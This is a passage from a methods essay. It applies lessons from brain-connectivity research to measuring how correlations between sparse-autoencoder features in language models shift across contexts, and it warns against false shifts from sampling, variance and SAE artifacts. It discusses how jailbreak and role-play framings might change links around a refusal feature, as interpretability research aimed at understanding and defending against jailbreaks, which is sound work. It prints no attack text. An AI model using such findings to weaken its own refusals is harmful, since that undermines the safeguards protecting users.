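In the earlier example, let $f_i$ be 1 when the chemistry feature is on and 0 when it is off, define $f_j$ the same way for dialogue, and set $c=0$ in context A. There, dialogue is on for 10% of tokens whether or not chemistry is on, so $b_0=0.1$ and $b_1=0$. If context B is $c=1$, dialogue is on for 60% of chemistry tokens and about 4% of the others, so the correlation shift appears in $b_3$, which is about 0.56. If context C is $c=1$ instead, dialogue is on for 20% of tokens with or without chemistry,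 so the level shift appears in $b_2$, which is 0.1, and $b_3=0$.

However, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of $f_j$ and divided by that of $f_i$, so it can change even when the correlation doesn't. If a jailbreak doubled every activation of $f_j$, for example, the slope would double and $b_3$ would not be zero, but the correlation would stay the same. Rescaling both features to the same spread within each context removes this problem, because the slope in each context is then the correlation.

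PPI results also depend heavily on the choice of seed. *SpARCD* (Yoffe, Ben-Zion and colleagues, 2026) applied PPI to scans of people with post-traumatic stress disorder who were matching either emotional faces or geometric shapes. It found 46 connections that differed between the two conditions when the seed was the right amygdala and 34 when it was the left, and the two sets had little in common outside the regions most closely tied to emotion. Testing every pair of features removes the need to choose a seed, but 16,000 features make about 128 million pairs, and correcting for that many tests makes weak effects hard to detect.

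Yoffe and colleagues designed SpARCD to compare two networks and find the regions whose connections differ most. It measures links with distance correlation, which can detect nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones. For each region, the method calculates how much the recordings from each pair of people differ. Two regions have a strong link if pairs whose recordings differ a lot in one region also tend to differ a lot in the other, so the link measures dependence across people rather than over time. In a language model, prompts could take the place of people, but they would need to have the same length and structure because the method compares recordings point by point.

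The links of each condition form a matrix $W$. With $C$ as the diagonal matrix of each region's total link weight, the next step is to compute the normalised Laplacian, $L = I - C^{-1/2}WC^{-1/2}$, which describes each link relative to the total links of the two regions it joins. For conditions $X$ and $Y$, SpARCD then computes

$$L_d = Q_X(I-L_Y)Q_X - Q_Y(I-L_X)Q_Y$$

Here $Q_X$ removes the $K$ dominant patterns of network $X$, and $Q_Y$ does the same for network $Y$. The first term is therefore what remains of network $Y$ without the main patterns of $X$, and the second is the reverse. The eigenvector $v$ of $L_d$ whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value gives each region $r$ a score:

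$$s(r)=\frac{|v(r)|}{\sum_{r'}|v(r')|}$$

Yoffe and colleagues repeat the calculation after randomly swapping the condition labels of whole blocks of each scan, to see which scores are too high to be due to chance. The equivalent for a language model would be to swap the labels of whole prompts, since neighbouring tokens are not independent.

In 113 people with PTSD, SpARCD found that the connectivity of 10 of 113 brain regions, mostly in visual areas, differed between viewing faces and viewing shapes. Faces and shapes look different, so the result may reflect visual differences as much as emotional ones. A comparison between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts has the same problem if the two sets of prompts also differ in wording or length.

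In simulations, SpARCD did better than PPI and pairwise tests when relationships were nonlinear, or when a chosen set of regions changed their links throughout the network. Simple pairwise tests did better when relationships were linear or when individual links changed. SpARCD's score identifies regions rather than pairs of regions, so it might show that a refusal feature's links had changed without testing which ones.

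### Where the analogy fails

Much of the dispute over changing connectivity in brains is about measurement. People move their heads in the scanner and become drowsy, and both can alter the correlations. The blood signal is also slow and indirect. In a language model, by contrast, researchers can record the activity exactly, at every layer and token. Running the same prompt again gives the same activity apart from tiny rounding differences. Researchers can also change one sentence and keep everything else fixed, as Mohapatra and Bassett did with their questions about arrows. SAE features are still estimates, however, because an SAE only approximates the model's activity.

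A language model also has no resting state. A brain stays active in a dark, quiet room, and when people do a task, researchers can subtract the average response to the task and correlate what is left. In a language model, the input determines all the activity, so subtracting the full response to the text would leave nothing. Correlations between features always come from differences between tokens or texts. Neuroscientists worry that two regions may look connected merely because both respond to the same picture. Researchers studying language models have to solve the equivalent problem by choosing texts carefully, since there is no background activity to correlate instead.

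### Fixed and changing structure in brains

In 2014, Michael Cole and colleagues compared brain networks at rest with networks during various tasks. The two shared 80% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.9, according to the group's later paper, *Activity flow over resting state networks shapes cognitive task activations* (2016). *Reconfigurable task-dependent functional coupling modes cluster around a core functional architecture* (2014) reports correlations of 0.69 to 0.82 between networks from 14 tasks, which ranged from staring at a fixed point to difficult classification.

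These comparisons show that networks are similar across tasks, but not how large the effect of a task is compared with other differences. *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors* (Gratton, Laumann and colleagues, 2018) used scans of nine people, who each rested and did four tasks in every one of ten sessions on different days. The average similarities between networks, converted to ordinary correlations, were as follows.

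| What two networks had in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Neither person, task nor session | 0.51 |
| Task | 0.54 |
| Person | 0.79 |
| Person and session | 0.81 |
| Person and task | 0.87 |

Two measurements of one person's brain network were clearly more alike when the person was doing the same task in both, but sharing a task made different people's networks barely more alike. So tasks changed connectivity, mostly in ways that varied from person to person. If language models vary in the same way, a correlation shift found in one model may not appear in another.

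Some of the apparent difference between tasks is noise. In *Within-individual precision mapping of brain networks exclusively using task data*, Du, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) compared correlation matrices from rest and from two tasks, after removing the average response to each task. With four runs of data, two matrices from the same person correlated at 0.80 on average if they came from the same condition and 0.71 if they came from different ones. Matrices from different people correlated at 0.32.

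The amount of data made a larger difference than the task. The correlation between task and rest was about 0.49 with one run of just under seven minutes per condition, and about 0.73 with four runs. This suggests that researchers studying language models should split the ordinary prompts in half and compare maps of the two halves before comparing a map of jailbreaks with a map of ordinary prompts. If the halves correlate at only 0.7, a correlation of 0.7 between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts is no evidence of a shift.

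A high overall similarity can also hide changes in a small part of the network. Kieliba, Madugula and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale intrinsic connectivity is consistent across varying task demands*, scanned 15 people for five minutes each while they rested, tapped the fingers of their right hand, watched videos of moving shapes, or tapped and watched at the same time. The tasks changed activity levels a great deal, but the overall pattern of connectivity stayed much the same. Pairs of regions that a task activated together were more strongly connected than other pairs, but this was also true at rest. On average, the change in connectivity from rest to task did not depend reliably on whether the task activated both regions, one or neither.

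Kieliba and colleagues found changes in connectivity only when they separated the networks' signals from one another. They computed one time series for each network and used all the series together to predict the activity at each point in the brain. This measures conditional dependence, meaning how strongly each point is linked to one network after accounting for the others. During the videos, connectivity within one visual network increased. While people tapped with the right hand, the area that controls the left hand became less connected to the rest of the movement network.

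These changes occurred only within networks whose activity the task had raised or lowered. The researchers note that changes in signal strength may explain them, so they are weaker evidence of a correlation shift than they first seem. The same approach could still be useful for language models, with modules of features in place of brain networks. If a jailbreak changed only the links around refusal, the correlation between two maps of 16,000 features would hardly change, but a test of the refusal module might detect the difference.

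Other studies found broader differences. Di, Gohel and colleagues (2013), in *Task vs. rest*, used published brain-imaging studies to build a network of regions that tend to be active in the same tasks. The strengths of its links correlated strongly with those of the resting network, but its modules were less distinct and some of its hubs had moved. Part of this difference could come from the method, since one network is based on activity across many studies and the other on correlations over time. Cole, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-task connectivity reveals flexible hubs for adaptive task control*, proposed that certain regions towards the front and top of the brain act as "flexible hubs", which quickly change their connections to suit the task. If language models have similar hubs, correlation shifts would be concentrated in a few features with many links.

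Activity levels are a poor guide to where correlations change. In *Similarity in evoked responses does not imply similarity in macroscopic network states*, Rasero, Betzel and colleagues (2024) found that tasks with similar activation patterns do not necessarily have similar correlation patterns. So even if the same features are active under a jailbreak and in ordinary conversation, their correlations may differ.

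If most connectivity stays the same across contexts, the choice of contexts affects how well researchers can map it. McCormick, Arnemann and colleagues (2022), in *Latent functional connectivity underlying multiple brain states*, treated the connectivity of each pair of regions in each condition as the sum of a part common to all conditions and a part specific to that one. They estimated the common part from rest and seven tasks, each time leaving out the condition they wanted to predict. With similar amounts of data, this estimate correlated at 0.66 to 0.71 with connectivity in the tasks they had left out, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 for connectivity at rest. By analogy, a baseline map of a neural network's features should probably cover many kinds of prompts, not just ordinary web text.

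### The case that small changes matter

Researchers broadly agree that connectivity changes when people switch between tasks. The main dispute is about people at rest, whose thoughts no one controls. Laumann and colleagues, for example, argued in 2017 that most of the apparent changes at rest come from sampling error, head movement and drowsiness. A language model always has an input that researchers can see and control, so studying one is closer to studying people doing tasks.

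Even at rest, though, brief changes in connectivity seem to carry information that average connectivity leaves out. Vidaurre, Llera and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioural relevance of spontaneous, transient brain network interactions in fMRI*, fitted eight-state HMMs to scans of 1,003 people. They tried to predict traits such as intelligence, personality and sleep quality, after accounting for differences in brain anatomy. Average connectivity explained most of the differences between people's scans and was better at predicting some traits, but some aspects of intelligence could be predicted only from how connectivity changed over time.

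To check that these predictions did not come from level shifts, Vidaurre and colleagues fitted two other kinds of HMM. One allowed only the average level of each region's signal to change between states, and the other allowed only its variance to change. Both predicted traits less well than the model in which covariance could change. Even the best model's predictions were weak, and they concern lasting differences between people, not what someone is doing at a given moment.

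Some changes in connectivity may have nothing to do with thought. Lurie and colleagues describe studies in which anaesthetised animals kept switching between connectivity states and stayed in each one for about as long as when they were awake. But they passed through fewer distinct states, and deeper anaesthesia reduced the number further.

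## How false shifts arise and how to rule them out

The measured correlation between two features can differ between contexts even when their relationship has not changed. Laumann, Snyder and Gratton (2024), in *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity*, regard distinguishing these false shifts from real ones as the central problem in brain research on changing connectivity. They surveyed 204 papers from 2022 and early 2023 and found that 79% used some form of sliding window. The median study had eight minutes of scanning per person, but they say that even a single average correlation takes 30 to 100 minutes or more to estimate reliably.

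### Too little data

The shortage of data affects estimates of changes in a correlation more than estimates of the correlation itself. Estimates become less certain as more measurements are multiplied together. A correlation multiplies two measurements, while its variance across windows squares that product and so multiplies four.

Laumann and colleagues simulated pairs of brain signals with a fixed true correlation, 1,000 times for each value. With less than two minutes of data, which is typical of a sliding window, the estimates for a true correlation of 0.1 overlapped with those for 0.7. It took about 50 minutes of data to distinguish 0.1 from 0.3.

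The same calculation for a language model uses the Fisher transformation, which replaces a correlation $r$ with

$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

For roughly normal data, the standard error of $z$ is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of independent observations. For a window of 103 independent tokens it is 0.1, and for the difference between two such windows it is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2}$, or about 0.14. Even if two features have a true correlation of zero in both windows, the two values of $z$ will differ by more than 0.28 in about one comparison in twenty.

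Large amounts of text are easy to obtain, however. By the standard that Laumann and colleagues used, about 350 independent tokens per context would be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.3. Sampling error is therefore a serious obstacle within one short text, but a much smaller one in a comparison over thousands of prompts.

Tokens from the same passage are often not independent, because a feature for a topic tends to stay on throughout. If each feature's activation correlates at 0.7 from one token to the next, and this correlation fades steadily with distance, 103 tokens carry about as much information as 35 independent ones, and the standard error of the difference rises to 0.25. Repeated text is a worse problem, because a token's activity depends only on that token and the ones before it. If 500 jailbreaks share the same 200-token opening, they supply 100,000 tokens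 from that opening but only 200 distinct measurements.

Detecting a shift in correlation takes far more text when the features are sparse. Two independent features that each fire on 1% of tokens will fire together by chance about once in 10,000 tokens. In a sample of that size, they will fire together two or more times about 26% of the time, so an increase from one to two is weak evidence of a real shift. In 100,000 tokens, the expected count is ten, and a count of twenty or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

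A statistically significant shift would be good evidence for one pair chosen in advance, but a dictionary of 16,384 features has 134,209,536 pairs. If researchers tested them all at the usual 5% level, about 6.7 million would seem to shift by chance. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of pairs, so a difference has to exceed 6.3 standard errors. With two windows of 103 tokens, a correlation of 0 in one window would have to reach about 0.71 in the other to pass.

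### Null models, and the case for real change

Laumann and colleagues recommend comparing real data with artificial data from a stationary null model. The two should have the same average correlations, the same balance of fast and slow fluctuations, and the same dependence of each moment on the ones before it. If the correlations vary as much from window to window in the artificial data as in the real data, the real data give no evidence of change. Laumann and colleagues report that resting scans usually differ little from such null models.

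One way to make the artificial data is phase randomisation, which breaks each recording into waves of different frequencies and shifts every wave by a random amount. Using the same shifts for all regions preserves the correlations between them. *Time‐Varying Brain Functional Reconfiguration Patterns Associated With Fatigue in Multiple Sclerosis* describes randomising each participant's data 50 times in this way and repeating the whole analysis on the result. The method suits smooth signals, but an SAE feature is usually zero and never negative, and phase randomisation would turn it into a continuous wave with negative values. Stationary surrogates can be used to test for change within a single text, but they have to preserve this sparseness. To compare contexts, it is easier to shuffle the context labels of whole prompts.

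A series of null models can also show what kind of change has occurred. *Arousal state alters brain network switching and moderates cognitive task performance* compares brain scans with four of them. The first keeps only the mean of the signals. The second also keeps their variance, the third adds each region's correlation with the average signal of the whole brain, and the fourth adds the average correlations between three networks. For each model, the researchers made 100 artificial recordings per scan and counted how often the artificial effect was larger than the real one. For SAE features, the first model could keep the firing rates, the second could add the spread of the activations, and the third could add each feature's correlation with the size of the residual stream. If artificial data that keep only the rates and spreads reproduce an apparent correlation shift, the shift can be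 explained without a change in the features' relationship.

Vidaurre (2024), in *Dynamic functional connectivity*, is more optimistic than Laumann and colleagues. Vidaurre attributes the sampling problems to particular methods and thinks technical improvements can deal with them. Changes within a scan may account for much less of the variation than differences between people, but they can still matter. Similarly, in genetics, the largest patterns of variation in a population usually reflect ancestry, and researchers remove them to find the smaller effects related to disease. Vidaurre also argues that any test for changing connectivity is valid only under a particular model of the signal, so no single test can settle whether connectivity changes in general.

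Some evidence suggests that better-designed models detect changes that others miss. Ahrends and colleagues measured how much of each person's scan a hidden Markov model assigned to its most common state. This share averaged 55% across their runs when they divided the brain into 80 anatomical regions, but 36% when they used 50 components derived from the scans. Too little data can also make such models miss a real change. Even a suitable model needs to be fitted more than once, because fitting has a random element and, according to *Toward stability of dynamic FC estimates in neuroimaging and electrophysiology*, different runs can give different results on the same data.

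The two sides disagree less about sampling than they seem to, since both want more data and fewer quantities to estimate. This disagreement should matter less for researchers who study language models, because they can generate as much model activity as they need, but more data will not reduce the remaining errors.

### Mixing, variance and shared input

Suppose two features each fire on half the tokens in chemistry passages, independently of each other, and never fire elsewhere. If half of all tokens come from chemistry passages, each feature fires on 25% of all tokens and both fire on 12.5%, twice the 6.25% expected if they were independent across the whole text. Their correlation across all tokens is 0.33, even though they are uncorrelated within chemistry passages.

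The reason is that a pooled covariance has two parts. If $G$ is the kind of text, then

$$\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)=E\big[\mathrm{cov}(X,Y\mid G)\big]+\mathrm{cov}\big(E[X\mid G],\,E[Y\mid G]\big)$$

The first part is the average covariance within each kind of text, which is zero here. The second comes from features whose average levels rise and fall together from one kind of text to another. If a jailbreak placed the same chemistry in a long story, so that only a tenth of the tokens were chemistry, the pooled correlation would rise to 0.47. This would look like a correlation shift, although only the proportions of the two kinds of text would have changed.

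The same thing happens over time when a task activates several brain regions together. In *Task activations produce spurious but systematic inflation of task functional connectivity estimates*, Cole, Ito and colleagues (2019) generated two random signals with a correlation of −0.10 and raised both by the same constant during two "task" blocks. The correlation over the whole recording rose to 0.79, but within the blocks it was still −0.07.

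In a more realistic simulation of 300 units, a test that should give false positives 1% of the time gave them for 42.58% of the pairs that had no connection. Subtracting the average response to the task, estimated separately for each unit, lowered the rate to 0.94%. Subtracting a standard response shape, a common shortcut, lowered it only to 20.34%. Most of the error came from the slow blood signal, since the rate was 1.99% in the same data before the scanner simulation was applied. Language models have no such signal, so there is good reason to expect a smaller problem in them, provided that researchers compare the same kinds of tokens.

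Variance can mislead even when the text is uniform. Let feature $X$ influence feature $Y$ through

$$Y = 0.5\,X + e$$

where the noise $e$ has a standard deviation of 1. If $X$ also has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is $0.5/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.45. If a new context doubles the standard deviation of $X$ to 2, the correlation becomes $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. The coupling is 0.5 in both contexts.

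Here a regression of $Y$ on $X$ would correctly show no change, while a regression of $X$ on $Y$ would give a slope of 0.4 in the first context and 1.0 in the second. So the regression methods from brain imaging solve the problem only if the researcher knows which feature depends on which. Rescaling both features within each context does not help, because it turns the slope back into a correlation.

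Duff, Makin and colleagues (2018), in *Disambiguating brain functional connectivity*, developed a test for this. It asks whether the changes in variance are large enough for added signal alone to explain the change in correlation. If the added activity in each region is unrelated to the other region, then

$$\rho_B = \frac{\sigma_{X,A}\,\sigma_{Y,A}}{\sigma_{X,B}\,\sigma_{Y,B}}\;\rho_A$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two conditions and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. In their simulation, the correlation started at 0.58 and both standard deviations rose by 20%. Unrelated activity then lowered the correlation to 0.40 on average. A single signal added to both regions raised it to between 0.64 and 0.71, depending on how the new signal related to the old ones. If they allowed any kind of added signal, the average result could lie anywhere from 0.02 to 0.86.

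Duff and colleagues applied the test to scans of people who rested, watched moving shapes or tapped their fingers. Added or removed signal could explain most of the changes in correlation, but not some increases between movement areas of the cortex and the cerebellum. Those increases are therefore better candidates for a real change in coupling. *Investigations into within- and between-subject resting-state amplitude variations* reports a more extreme case, in which connectivity differed between two back-to-back scans. Under the same test, stronger signals could explain every difference.

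Passing the test means that the data can be explained without a change in coupling. It does not prove that coupling stayed the same, because the range of added signals is so wide. The test also assumes normally distributed signals, so for sparse features researchers would have to estimate the uncertainty another way, such as by resampling prompts.

Shared input can also make a change appear in the wrong place. In an example in *Spectral dynamic causal modeling*, one brain region starts to influence a second. Their correlation rises by 0.51, but the correlation between the second region and a third rises by 0.78, even though the link between those two has not changed. Similarly, if a jailbreak changed how one feature affects another, the largest correlation shift might appear in a different pair.

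Measures of conditional dependence help rule out false shifts when researchers have recorded the shared input. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ each equal a third feature $Z$ plus their own noise, and $Z$ and both noises have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is 0.5, and it rises to 0.8 if the standard deviation of $Z$ doubles. The partial correlation, which removes what $Z$ predicts from both features, is zero in both contexts. But this works only if $Z$ is in the dictionary. If $X$ and $Y$ influence $Z$ instead, controlling for $Z$ can make independent features look related.

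### Differences between the prompts

Jailbreaks are often longer than ordinary requests, and length affects any measure that counts features as present or absent in a whole prompt. For example, the two independent features that each fire on 1% of tokens appear individually in 63% of 100-token prompts and together in 40%. They appear together in nearly 99% of 500-token prompts, so their Jaccard similarity rises from 0.46 to 0.99 only because the prompts are longer.

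Token position can also create false shifts. *Brain-wide functional connectivity artifactually inflates throughout functional magnetic resonance imaging scans* (2024) reports that measured connectivity rises during a brain scan because of a blood-flow signal unrelated to nerve activity. Similarly, if two features in a language model both tend to be more active later in a text, pooling early and late tokens will make them correlate. Longer prompts contain more late tokens, so the measured correlation would change with prompt length.

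A template's vocabulary can also produce a false shift. If a role-play template uses the phrase "fictional character" several times, features that respond to either word will have more chances to fire together. Researchers can leave those tokens out and see whether the shift remains, but the phrase may still affect later tokens, since attention heads carry information forward from the template. Some of that information is what researchers want to study. Comparing several templates with different wording would help separate the effect of role-play from the effect of a particular phrase.

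### Distortions from the sparse autoencoder

All the errors so far would occur even if every SAE feature matched one concept in the model perfectly. In practice, an SAE often spreads one concept over several features, and this feature splitting gets worse as the SAE grows. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an SAE with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines split features as covering sets of inputs that barely overlap, so they almost never fire together, even though they belong to the same concept.

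The "animal" feature that missed elephants is a case of feature absorption. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes another case, in which a feature for US cities fails to fire on "New York" and "Detroit", and features for those cities fire instead. Using one feature instead of two lowers the SAE's sparsity penalty.

Suppose that in ordinary prompts the city feature often fires together with a travel feature, mostly in sentences about Boston and Chicago. If the role-play prompts are set in New York, the correlation between the two features weakens, even though the model may still connect cities and travel in the same way. Splitting causes the same problem if a new context has more questions and fewer commas. In both cases, the model's use of the concept can stay the same while the SAE assigns it to different features.

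An SAE can also merge correlated concepts. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging and demonstrated it with a one-feature SAE trained on artificial data containing two concepts. When the concepts were independent, the feature matched the first one. When the second occurred only together with the first, the feature also included the second, about a quarter as strongly as the first. When each concept was less likely to occur if the other was present, the feature included a negative amount of the second. This happens because reconstructing both concepts imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other.

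To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2b, researchers trained SAEs, added 64 new features, and continued training. Any old features that had contained parts of the new ones should then lose those parts. The loss was much larger in small SAEs, but even in the largest, which had 65,536 features, it was above the level expected from noise. Absorption gets worse in larger SAEs, so no size avoids both problems.

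Hedging, in which an SAE mixes a concept it has no separate feature for into other features, can create a correlation shift between unrelated features. Suppose two SAE features for unrelated concepts each include a third, missing concept with a weight of 0.25. If every concept has a standard deviation of 1, the two features correlate at 0.06. If a new context triples the missing concept's standard deviation, they correlate at 0.36. Refusal could be such a missing concept, because SAEs trained on general text mostly lack good features for it and jailbreaks are meant to change it.

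Some SAE designs make features compete. A Top-K SAE with K set to 32 keeps the 32 strongest features and sets the rest to zero. If a role-play prompt adds five stronger features, a feature ranked 30th falls to 35th and turns off. Two weak features could therefore stop firing together even though neither has become weaker.

Finally, the SAE may simply describe unusual prompts badly. Researchers can check this by computing the share of the activity that the SAE fails to reproduce, separately for each context:

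$$\frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t-\hat{x}_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector in that context. If the SAE misses 20% of the variation in ordinary prompts and 40% in jailbreaks, the correlations describe different portions of the model's activity. But a good score does not guarantee that the SAE has learned good feature directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which SAEs whose feature directions could barely move from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

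### A protocol for comparing two contexts

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct. For example, researchers might test whether role-play changes the correlation between a refusal feature and a feature for dangerous chemistry. They write a set of requests and place each one after several role-play framings and several neutral ones with the same number of tokens. They measure only the request tokens, which then have the same wording and position in both contexts. The framing has to come before the request, because otherwise the activity on the request tokens would be identical in both versions. To study the model's answers, the researchers can feed it the same written answer in both versions, because a refusal and a full reply would differ in vocabulary and length.

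Next, the researchers remove level effects. For each token of a request, they average a feature's activation over all the role-play framings and subtract that average, then do the same for the neutral framings. This is equivalent to subtracting the average response to a task, and it removes the effect of the request's wording as well as any level shift. The remaining variation shows how two features vary together from one framing to another. This is narrower than their correlation over ordinary text, and measuring it requires many framings of each kind, not just many tokens. The researchers should also report firing rates and standard deviations for each context, and check whether changes in variance could explain the result.

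To test significance, the researchers randomly swap the labels "role-play" and "neutral" between matched framings, keeping all the tokens of a prompt together, and recompute every correlation shift. They have to remove the level effects before shuffling, because otherwise the shuffled groups would mix prompts with different averages, which creates correlations. Rescaling each feature to the same spread in both contexts also helps. To account for the number of pairs, they can record the largest shift among all pairs in each shuffle and accept an observed shift only if it is larger than 95% of these.

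Comparisons of whole maps can also be distorted by false links and by the cutoff used to remove weak ones. Drakesmith, Caeyenberghs and colleagues (2015), in *Overcoming the effects of false positives and threshold bias*, added false links to a cleaned-up map of nerve pathways in the brain. A single false link significantly affected all four network measures they tested. Removing weak links reduced this effect but biased the measures. When they artificially damaged half of 248 real maps, some measures differed between the damaged and undamaged maps only within a limited range of cutoffs. They recommend testing many cutoffs against shuffled labels and trusting effects that persist over a run of neighbouring cutoffs.

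Any pair that stands out among 134 million probably looks stronger than it is, because it stands out partly by luck. The researchers should choose pairs using one half of the prompts and measure the shift in the other half. Each request and each framing should appear in only one half. A stricter version holds back whole types of role-play to test whether the shift occurs in role-play generally or only in a few templates.

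The last step is to repeat the comparison with a second SAE, ideally of a very different size. The researchers compare the contexts separately in each SAE and match features between the two SAEs by the tokens on which they fire in ordinary text. A shift caused by hedging should shrink in the larger SAE, and one caused by absorption should grow. Both SAEs might still share a fault, such as a missing refusal feature. So for a few important concepts, the researchers can use labelled examples instead of an SAE to find a direction for each concept, then measure how those directions correlate in the model's original activity.

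## Changes over the course of a single text

Context changes within a text as well as between texts. Each token has more text before it than the last, so the same two features might correlate differently at the 20th token than at the 500th. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how a model's activity changes along a text and argued that standard SAEs are poorly suited to capturing these changes.

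### What changes as the model reads

Lubana and colleagues ran texts from The Pile through Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and looked at how the activation vectors depend on their position in the text. To estimate how many dimensions the activity occupies at position $t$, they took the vector at that position from $M$ different texts and computed

$$d(t)=\frac{M^2-M}{\sum_{i\neq j}\cos^2\!\big(x_t^{(i)},x_t^{(j)}\big)}$$

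The estimated number of dimensions is one divided by the average squared cosine similarity between two texts. If that average is 0.01, the estimate is 100 dimensions. In both models, the estimate rose steadily with position in the text.

The formula compares different texts, so it measures how varied the activity is across them. It doesn't show that later activations contain more concepts, which is how Lubana and colleagues interpret the result. If every text had just one active feature, picked at random from 100 features at right angles to each other, two texts would share a feature 1% of the time. The estimate would be 100, even though each activation contained only one concept. The result could instead arise because texts on different subjects become less alike as they go on.

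They also measured autocorrelation, here the cosine similarity between a token's vector and the vectors 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In a stationary text, this similarity would depend only on the distance between the two tokens, but in both models it also depended on the tokens' position in the text.

For comparison, they built a stationary surrogate for each measure. For the number of dimensions, they shuffled the tokens within each text. The number then stayed nearly constant, so the rise in the real texts is unlikely to be due to chance. For autocorrelation, they replaced all the values at a given distance with their average. This makes the surrogate flat and removes random variation, so unlike most null models, it cannot show how large a difference chance would produce.

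Finally, they measured how much of a token's activation vector its context can account for. They subtracted the average activation across texts, then found the combination of earlier tokens' vectors closest to the current one. With 500 earlier tokens, this combination explained up to 80% of the variance. The calculation uses the current vector to find the best combination, so it does not predict that vector from context alone. Some of the fit would also occur by chance, but 500 random directions would explain only about 22% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, whose vectors have 2,304 entries. A stricter baseline would use 500 tokens from an unrelated text, because all texts share some common directions.

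### From positions to features

Autocorrelation and the 80% figure both describe correlations between positions in a text. A correlation between features compares two features on the same token. To see how the two are related, write each activation as a sum of features, $x_t=\sum_i f_i(t)\,d_i$, and assume that the directions $d_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles. The dot product of the activations at positions $s$ and $t$, which is the cosine similarity before dividing by the vectors' lengths, is then

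$$x_s\cdot x_t=\sum_i f_i(s)\,f_i(t)$$

Every term compares a feature with itself at another position, and none involves two different features. Overlapping directions would add some small cross terms.

Suppose two features are each on for half of a text, in long stretches. In one text the stretches are independent, and in another they always coincide. The average dot product between positions is the same in both texts, but the phi coefficient between the features is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) also points out that different features can produce the same similarity between positions.

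Autocorrelation can change even when features stay on for just as long. Suppose every activation is the sum of a fixed vector of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 1, at right angles to it. Two activations then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the unrelated part grows to length 2 later in the text, the similarity falls to 0.2. Subtracting the average activation at each position would remove this effect.

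The number of dimensions bears more directly on correlations, because it depends on how features vary together at one position. Two features that always fire in fixed proportion span one dimension, and they span two if they start to fire separately. But the number also rises when a wider range of features becomes active, which is a level shift rather than a change in correlation.

The evidence that activity is non-stationary is good, but it doesn't establish that correlations shift. Neither Lubana and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues compared the correlation between the same two features early and late in a text. A study could do this by placing each of many passages after 50 tokens of earlier text and after 450, using many different openings, and measuring the correlations only within the passages.

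### Why standard SAEs assume independence over time

The assumption follows from the way the training loss adds up. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss of a standard SAE is

$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t-\hat{x}_t\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert f_t\rVert_1$$

Making $L$ as small as possible is the same as making $e^{-L}$ as large as possible, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

$$e^{-L}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lVert x_t-\hat{x}_t\rVert^2}\;\times\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\alpha\lVert f_t\rVert_1}$$

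In Bayesian terms, the first product measures how well the features explain the activity. The second acts as a prior, which gives the probability of each set of feature activations before observing the activity. Because the prior splits into one factor per token, the tokens are independent under it. Every factor has the same form, so the prior is also stationary. Lubana and colleagues derive the equivalent result for Top-K and JumpReLU SAEs, and for BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active features over a batch of tokens.

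The penalty $\lVert f_t\rVert_1$ is a sum over features, so the prior also treats the features on a token as independent of each other. For a Top-K SAE, the prior makes every set of K features equally likely at every token.

A prior doesn't force the trained features to be independent. The encoder reads activity that already contains information from earlier tokens, and Clarke and colleagues found clusters of correlated features in ordinary SAEs. The derivation shows that training doesn't reward continuity. If two sets of feature activations reconstruct a text equally well and are equally sparse, they have the same loss, even if one keeps the same features active from token to token while the other keeps switching.

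### When too few features are active

The prior also gives the number of active features the same distribution at every position. If describing later tokens takes more features, an SAE may have too few active. Suppose the activity near some point can vary in $m$ independent directions, but the SAE may use only $K$ features at a time, with $K$ smaller than $m$. Lubana and colleagues prove that an SAE with low error must then use different features for some points that lie close together. A fixed set of $K$ features can reproduce variation in at most $K$ directions, so an SAE that used the same set for every nearby point would miss the rest and have high error.

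For example, suppose part of the activity varies freely across a plane ($m=2$) and the SAE can use only one active feature to represent it. If the dictionary has 36 features for this plane, spaced 10° apart, every activation is within 5° of the nearest feature, and the squared error stays below 1%. But an activation at 4° turns on the feature at 0°, while one at 6° turns on the feature at 10°, so two almost identical activations have no active feature in common.

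This could look like a correlation shift. Suppose a refusal feature fires on 100 of every 1,000 tokens, and the plane is active on only those tokens. Early in the texts, 80 of the 100 activations are closest to 0° and 20 to 10°. Later, the activity drifts by a few degrees and the counts reverse. The phi coefficient between the refusal feature and the 0° feature falls from 0.88 to 0.43, even though the refusal feature still fires exactly when the plane is active. If the 0° and 10° features are merged, phi is 1 both early and late. Before accepting a shift, researchers could therefore merge features with nearly parallel directions and check whether the shift remains.

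The proof doesn't show how often switching happens, or that it becomes more common later in a text. That would depend on how many ways activity can vary around a single point, which the estimate across texts doesn't measure. Existing SAEs also call for caution. When Lubana and colleagues tried them, the results were so inconsistent from one SAE to another that the team trained new ones.

### Separating predictable from novel activity

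Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), which splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part:

$$x_t \approx D\,z_{p,t}+D\,z_{n,t}$$

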